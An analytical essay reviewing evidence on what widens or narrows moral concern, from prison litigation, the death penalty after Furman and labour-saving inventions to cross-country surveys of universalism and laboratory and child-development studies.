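American courts rarely intervened in prison conditions until the 1960s. In 1965 a federal court ordered an Arkansas prison to change its practices. The legal scholars Malcolm Feeley and Edward Rubin call this the first such order by an American court. Within a decade, prisons in 25 states were under comprehensive court orders. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs was unconstitutional.

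Over the same period, punishment became harsher. Every state passed at least one mandatory sentencing law between 1975 and 1985, and the number of prisoners kept rising. By 2014, 44 states had "supermax" prisons, which hold every inmate in solitary confinement. Prisoners' new legal protections expanded the societal circle, but it also contracted as states locked up more people and isolated some of them indefinitely.

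Harris suggests that the lawsuits may have contributed to this. A state that loses a case about crowded prisons can comply by building more prisons, and litigation may also have enlarged the prison bureaucracy. Small victories could also have distracted advocates from sentencing.

None of this is well established. Crime rose in the 1960s and 1970s, politicians competed to look tough, and victims' groups campaigned for longer sentences, so imprisonment would probably have grown even without the lawsuits. Not all advocates were distracted, since the American Civil Liberties Union and others called for a halt to prison building from 1976. Comparing the growth of imprisonment in states under court orders with its growth in similar states without them would be a better test. Harris concedes that it isn't clear whether advocates could have changed the larger trend.

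### The backlash after *Furman*

Executions in the United States fell from 199 in 1935 to none in the late 1960s, before the Supreme Court intervened. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Court held that the death penalty as states then applied it was unconstitutional. States wrote new laws, the Court upheld some of them in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), and executions resumed.

Harris describes this as a backlash against a victory that the movement had won in court but could not defend elsewhere. Its focus on litigation had discouraged the growth of a grassroots movement. Supporters of executions also used earlier reform work to draft and defend new laws that met the Court's restrictions. They relied on the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of legal experts, had written, apparently as a fundamental challenge to capital punishment.

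*Furman* clearly caused part of this reaction, because legislatures that wanted to keep the death penalty had to replace the laws it had struck down. It is less clear that the ruling made the public more punitive. The Opportunity Agenda's *Death Penalty Case Study* (2022) points to growing fear of crime, sensational news coverage of murders, and law-and-order politics with a racial undertone. The timing fits this explanation at least as well, because the share of Americans who thought courts were too soft on criminals was already growing in the late 1960s, before *Furman*.

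Around half of the countries that have abolished the death penalty for all crimes since the 1970s are European, and Harris thinks a shift in elite opinion was behind much of this. Abolition led by elites therefore doesn't always end in reversal. In the United States, however, state legislatures could respond to *Furman* with new death penalty laws, and the abolition movement had little organised support to stop them.

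### Do inventions widen the circle?

People may do more for others when they have to give up less. Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in a Bloomberg column that technology can improve moral conduct because it lets people do the right thing without sacrificing their own interests. In Figueroa and Fouka's model of the antislavery campaign, *s* is the income a group would lose from reform. An invention can lower *s*, and the group may then support reform without caring any more than before.

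The Entrepreneurs Network's *The easy option* gives the example of George Smart's mechanical chimney sweep, without which it is hard to imagine Britain ending the use of climbing boys when it did. Smart's invention made a ban easier from 1803, but children kept climbing chimneys, and Parliament did not pass an effective ban until 1875.

Household appliances are another popular example. Mukunda cites research by the economists Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu, who found that as washing machines and similar goods became cheaper, women spent less time on housework and more of them took paid jobs. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan points out that standards of cleanliness also rose, which used up some of the time saved. In *Should animals, plants, and robots have the same rights as you?*, Samuel (2019) adds the bicycle, which let women travel independently, and the printing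 press, which spread humanitarian ideas. Samuel warns against assuming that technology is the main cause.

Washing machines and bicycles gave women more time and independence, which they could use to press their own claims. Printing presses spread both good and bad arguments. Of these inventions, only the chimney device clearly made it easier for people to act on concern for someone else.

Advocates of new meat substitutes often cite whaling. Prindle Institute's *A Question of Motivation* repeats the argument of Paul Shapiro's book *Clean Meat* that whaling declined because kerosene became cheaper than whale oil, not because people listened to moral arguments. Even if this is right, it involves no growth in moral consideration, since people who switched to kerosene for its price spared whales without caring about them.

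Wagner notes in *Whale blubber and horse manure* that whale oil production began to fall about a decade before the whaling fleet reached its peak size, because whalers were running out of whales. Kerosene did end the use of whale oil for lighting, but Chemistry World's *A reminder that technological developments aren’t sufficient to solve environmental problems* describes how new technology then let whalers routinely catch blue and fin whales, which earlier hunters could not. Steamships could keep up with faster whales, harpoon cannons could kill the largest, and compressors pumped air into carcasses that would otherwise have sunk. Whalers killed nearly 30,000 blue whales in the 1930–31 season, and more sperm whales in the 1950s than in the whole first half of the nineteenth century, according to Resilience's *Why Oil Didn’t Save the Whales* (2020).

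Breakthrough Journal's *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice* defends the older view against these critics. One critic, Conway, argues that the technology needed to replace sperm whale oil in the twentieth century came after a ban on whaling. If so, the law helped produce the substitute, rather than the reverse.

Cars replaced working horses, but Rouk points out that the same industrialisation helped create factory farming, which has probably caused far more suffering than cars prevented. Cheap machinery makes it easier both to spare animals and to use them, and people's existing concern for the animals affects which they choose.

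A substitute also has to win customers. The Sentience Institute studied the adoption of genetically modified food partly to learn how the public might receive meat grown from cells. Its finding about awareness and hostility suggests that people can resist even a useful technology. Plant-based meat has struggled with higher prices and a reputation for being heavily processed. Mukunda, who enjoys steak but thinks future generations will find meat-eating shocking, expects most people to keep eating meat until a substitute is clearly cheaper or better.

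## What widens and narrows concern across people and societies

The effects of campaigns and inventions depend on the concern people already have. Psychologists and economists have used surveys and experiments to study why some people and societies care more about outsiders than others do.

Feeling safe may lead people to care about outsiders. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good" that becomes common and stable only where life is no longer harsh. They start from a standard evolutionary account, in which morality developed because it helped members of a group cooperate. They point out that this account can't explain why so many people today care about those outside their own group, though some writers infer from it that the moral circle has little room left to grow.

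Their solution is that moral psychology adjusts to its surroundings. Water fleas grow armour if they detect chemical traces of predators. Similarly, people develop an exclusive morality when they see signs that outsiders might attack, exploit or infect them, or compete with them for resources. Where such signs are rare, people can develop an inclusive morality.

If this is right, concern for outsiders should be wider in places that have overcome violence, scarcity and disease, and should shrink if those conditions return. It should also shrink if enough people merely come to believe that outsiders threaten them, because people learn about threats from each other as well as from experience.

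### Security and the size of the circle

So far, surveys have not shown that safer or richer countries have wider moral circles. *Moral expansiveness around the world* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2023) used the Moral Expansiveness Scale to survey 6,665 people at universities in 36 countries. Differences between countries accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores. National income, general prosperity, democracy and the homicide rate did not detectably predict scores.

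This is not a strong test. The participants were 22 years old on average, and students may differ less between countries than the general populations do. The model also included all four national measures at once, and it can't separate their effects well because rich countries also tend to be prosperous, democratic and safe. The margins of error were about one to three points either way.

Within countries, people's scores varied with their views of their own society. Scores rose by 0.88 points for each unit of trust in other people. They fell by 0.53 for each unit of perceived gap between rich and poor, and by 0.36 for each unit of belief that the social fabric was breaking down. These effects are small compared with the standard deviation of 13.2 points. Kirkland and colleagues suggest that a large perceived gap narrows the circle by eroding trust, but caring about strangers may instead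 make it easier to trust them. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of actual inequality, did not predict scores.

In *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality* (2023), Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues analysed answers from 50,396 people in 67 countries, who had placed themselves on an 11-step social ladder. People on lower rungs said they would give slightly more to charity, although the researchers had predicted that people who felt poor would care less about being moral.

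Status was almost unrelated to the size of people's moral circles. A rise of one standard deviation in status was associated with a circle 0.01 standard deviations larger in the full sample, and 0.02 smaller in the 28 countries with nationally representative samples. The paper's abstract nevertheless links low status to a larger moral circle. People in more unequal countries reported slightly larger circles (a standardised coefficient of 0.08), but in the representative samples the coefficient fell to 0.03 and was not statistically significant.

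These results count against the idea that feeling poor narrows people's moral concern. They are less of a problem for Buchanan and Powell's view, because someone can feel poor without feeling threatened by outsiders.

### Splitting $1,000 with a stranger

The best evidence on wealth comes from questions that Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden added to the Gallup World Poll for *Universalism* (2025). Nationally representative samples totalling about 64,000 people in 60 countries imagined having to divide $1,000, or a comparable local sum, between two people with the same standard of living. In some questions, one recipient was a relative, friend, neighbour, or someone of the respondent's religion or ethnicity, and the other was a stranger from the same country. In another, one was a compatriot and the other could come from anywhere in the world.

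Respondents could not keep any of the money, so their answers show how they weigh other people against each other, not how generous they are. Suppose someone gives weight *a* to a friend's welfare and weight *b* to a stranger's, and the benefit of extra money falls in proportion to how much a person already has. They will give the friend this share:

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

With weights of 3 and 1, the friend gets $750 and the stranger $250. Someone with weights of 6 and 2 cares twice as much about both but splits the money the same way.

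On average, respondents gave the more distant person 37%. Country averages ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. Asking people to do what was morally right barely changed their answers, which suggests that many people think they ought to favour their own.

People in richer countries were, if anything, less universalist. The correlation between universalism and income per head was −0.24, just short of statistical significance. It was −0.43 for splits between people in the same country and about zero for splits between compatriots and foreigners. Within each country, richer people also tended to give slightly less to the more distant person.

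Ethiopia, Zambia and Nigeria scored higher on universalism than every rich country, which is some evidence against the view that wealth widens concern. One reply is that universalism measures only how people divide their help between strangers and friends, so people who get richer could do more for both without their universalism changing. The questions also left out animals and future generations.

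Buchanan and Powell's account could still fit Israel, which is rich but had one of the lowest averages, because repeated wars may have left people there feeling threatened. This reasoning doesn't work for Ethiopia, which had the highest average even though a civil war broke out there during the survey period. Testing whether security explains the differences between countries would require measuring the threats people perceive, because income is a poor substitute.

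### Caring about the people one depends on

In *Moral Boundaries*, Enke (2023) reviews the rival explanation that people extend concern to those they need to cooperate with. People who rely on relatives and neighbours for work and help have good reason to be loyal to them, while those who trade with strangers do better with a morality that covers strangers.

The economist Guido Tabellini turned this idea into a model in which parents choose which values to teach. If only local people punish cheats, parents have little reason to raise a child who cooperates with distant strangers, because the strangers probably won't cooperate in return. If courts enforce agreements over long distances, universalist values become more useful, so parents teach them more.

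On this account, tight extended families should go with low universalism. So should a history of irrigation, because farmers have to build and maintain the channels with their neighbours. Christianity should have the opposite effect, because the Western Church restricted cousin marriage and broke up extended families. Cappelen and colleagues checked these predictions across countries:

| National characteristic | Correlation with universalism | After adjusting for income |
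|---|---|---|
| Tight kinship in the past | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.42 |
| Cousin marriage today | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Irrigation in the past | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |

All the correlations have the predicted sign, but the one for kinship is weak until the researchers adjust for income. Neighbouring countries also share much of their history, so 60 countries provide far fewer than 60 independent tests. The finding about income is a problem for this account too, because people in rich countries deal with strangers all the time.

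Comparisons within one country are more convincing. In experiments in Greenland, hunters and fishermen living largely outside the market economy often cheated anonymous strangers, but did so far less when the other person was also a hunter or fisherman. In rural Ethiopia, people who lived further from a market were less willing to cooperate with strangers. Both patterns could have other causes, since remote places differ in many ways. Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo avoided this problem by giving randomly chosen Israelis money to trade on the stock market. The traders' political views moved left, in ways that Enke considers universalist. Such views are an indirect measure of concern, however.

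Dependence on distant partners may not explain why industrialists in the British Parliament used universalist language, since merchants depended on such partners at least as much and did not clearly use it.

### Living under democracy

Democracy might widen concern by making people take decisions together with strangers. Cappelen and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The researchers first compared people of different ages within each country, allowing for the general tendency of older people to be less universalist. Young people have spent a larger share of their lives under democracy than old people where it arrived a few decades ago, but the reverse can be true where it collapsed recently. The researchers measured this exposure by averaging the country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, over each respondent's lifetime. Each extra point of democracy was associated with 0.38 percentage points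 more for the distant person, so a lifetime at 10 instead of 0 would add less than four points to an average of 37.

The study also compared migrants who now live in the same country but were born in different ones. Among roughly 2,700 migrants, each additional point on the birth country's democracy score was associated with 0.20 to 0.28 percentage points more for the distant person. The association was larger for strangers in the same country, at about 0.45 percentage points, and there was no clear association for foreigners.

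The agreement between two such different methods strengthens the evidence, but neither result is secure. People who leave an autocracy may be unusual, and the age-group result depends on how the researchers cleaned the data. About 11% of all splits gave less to the closer person, often, it seems, because a respondent or interviewer had mixed up the recipients. The researchers reversed about half of these splits, and without that correction the age-group result is not statistically significant. Cappelen and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

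### How concern narrows

In 2018 the leader of a German soup kitchen announced that it would stop serving Syrian refugees because it could not meet the demand. He had volunteered there for 12 years so, as Enke points out, he was hardly selfish. He put Germans first because "these are our people". Scarcity narrowed the group he helped, but he may always have cared more about Germans and only then had to choose between them and the refugees.

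The same uncertainty affects research on persecution. The economists Sascha Becker and Luigi Pascali studied anti-Semitism in Germany over 600 years. Before the Reformation began in 1517, Catholic rules against lending at interest left moneylending almost entirely to Jews. Afterward, Protestants could enter the business and stood to gain by turning people against their Jewish competitors. Persecution and anti-Jewish publications increased in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones.

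Old prejudices shared by the whole country can't explain why Protestant and Catholic areas diverged. But competition may have given Protestants a reason to act on hostility they already felt, and we can't tell from a count of attacks whether that happened or their concern really shrank. The publications are slightly better evidence of shrinking concern, because their writers were trying to spread hostility. The study's findings also fit both theories. Protestants no longer depended on Jews, as the cooperation account requires, but competition for resources is also on Buchanan and Powell's list of threats.

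Mutual dependence between groups may protect people from violence for a long time. In medieval South Asian ports, Muslims had advantages in Indian Ocean shipping, so Hindus and Muslims gained from working together. Jha found that these towns had fewer Hindu–Muslim riots even in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

Some researchers have studied the media's effect on values instead of violence. Marco Manacorda, Guido Tabellini and Andrea Tesei compared parts of Europe that got fast mobile internet at different times. They found that access made people's values less universalist and increased support for parties opposed to immigration and minority rights. Tim Hua found that exposure to Fox News made American voters less universalist.

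These findings fit Buchanan and Powell's prediction that people can become more exclusive when only their beliefs about outsiders change. A change in stated values is better evidence of shrinking concern than a rise in attacks. However, universalism is a relative measure, so some of the change may be greater warmth towards one's own group. Mobile internet also brought people many things besides messages about threats.

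### Changing people's answers in the laboratory

Experiments can test how feeling threatened changes people's moral circles. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) describes studies in which reminders of death led people to exclude outsiders and draw a sharper line between humans and animals. Competition over scarce resources can also bring out bias against other groups. These findings are some of the most direct support for Buchanan and Powell.

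But trivial changes to a task also change people's answers. People end up with larger circles when they decide whom to exclude than when they decide whom to include. They also report larger circles after naming three beings that deserve concern than after the harder task of naming fifteen. A shift on a questionnaire may therefore be a poor predictor of later behavior.

Song, Klebl and Bastian (2023), in *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self*, used virtual reality to widen people's moral concern. About half of 125 Australian students viewed the Earth from space through a headset while an Icelandic rock song played. The others counted lines of latitude and longitude on a model globe. The students then rated their moral concern for 16 kinds of beings and places, from refugees to coral reefs, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had seen the Earth from space averaged 4.94 and the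 others averaged 4.34, a difference of half a standard deviation.

Song and colleagues took this measurement only once, right after the experience, so the result doesn't show that the effect lasted beyond the session. In two earlier experiments, their videos inspired awe, but viewers didn't report detectably more moral concern than people who watched a dull video. In the headset experiment, the novelty of the equipment or the music may have contributed to the difference.

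Meeting people from another group is a more practical way to change attitudes. Economists have repeatedly found that contact with ethnic minorities reduces prejudice against them. But Enke notes that these studies don't establish whether contact with one group makes people care more about others. If it doesn't, contact would widen the moral circle only one group at a time.

### Children and the role of reasoning

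*When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that children sometimes start with wide moral concern and narrow it as they grow up. One might expect the reverse if reasoning widens the circle, as Singer argued.

In one study, children aged five to ten heard about a child who was hungry or had fallen over, and said whether a bystander had to help. In Germany and the United States, younger children thought parents, friends and strangers all had to help, while older children thought only parents did. Younger American children were more likely than older ones to think a bystander had to help someone far away. When choosing whom to save, American children tended to save two dogs over one person, while adults saved one person over even 100 dogs.

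Other evidence suggests that concern for others widens during childhood. Older children donate more stickers to strangers than younger children do, and give up more of their own rewards to correct inequalities that affect others. Marshall and colleagues focus on judgements about who ought to help, and think the evidence on children's behaviour is too mixed to support firm conclusions.

The findings weaken the idea that people start with narrow concern and need reasoning to widen it. In another American study, children aged three to five already justified helping strangers by saying things like "She needs help". Older children often gave reasons for a narrower duty, such as that everyone gets to choose what they want to do. Reasoning can widen or narrow concern, depending on the values people start from.

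This is compatible with Singer's account. Young children may judge so broadly because they haven't yet learned that helping one person can mean not helping another. Once they know this, they may need arguments to keep their concern wide. Singer was also explaining how adults justify themselves to each other over generations, which studies of children don't test.

Children's circles do not narrow with age everywhere. Older children in India and Japan generally still thought friends and strangers had to help, and in Uganda older children were more likely than younger ones to think so. This is further evidence against a simple link between wealth and wide concern. Yet when adults split the $1,000, Indians, Japanese and Ugandans gave strangers a smaller share than Americans and Germans did. The children were judging whether someone should help when nobody else needed anything, whereas for the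 adults, giving more to one person meant giving less to another. The two results are compatible, because a society can teach people that they must help strangers but have a stronger duty to family.
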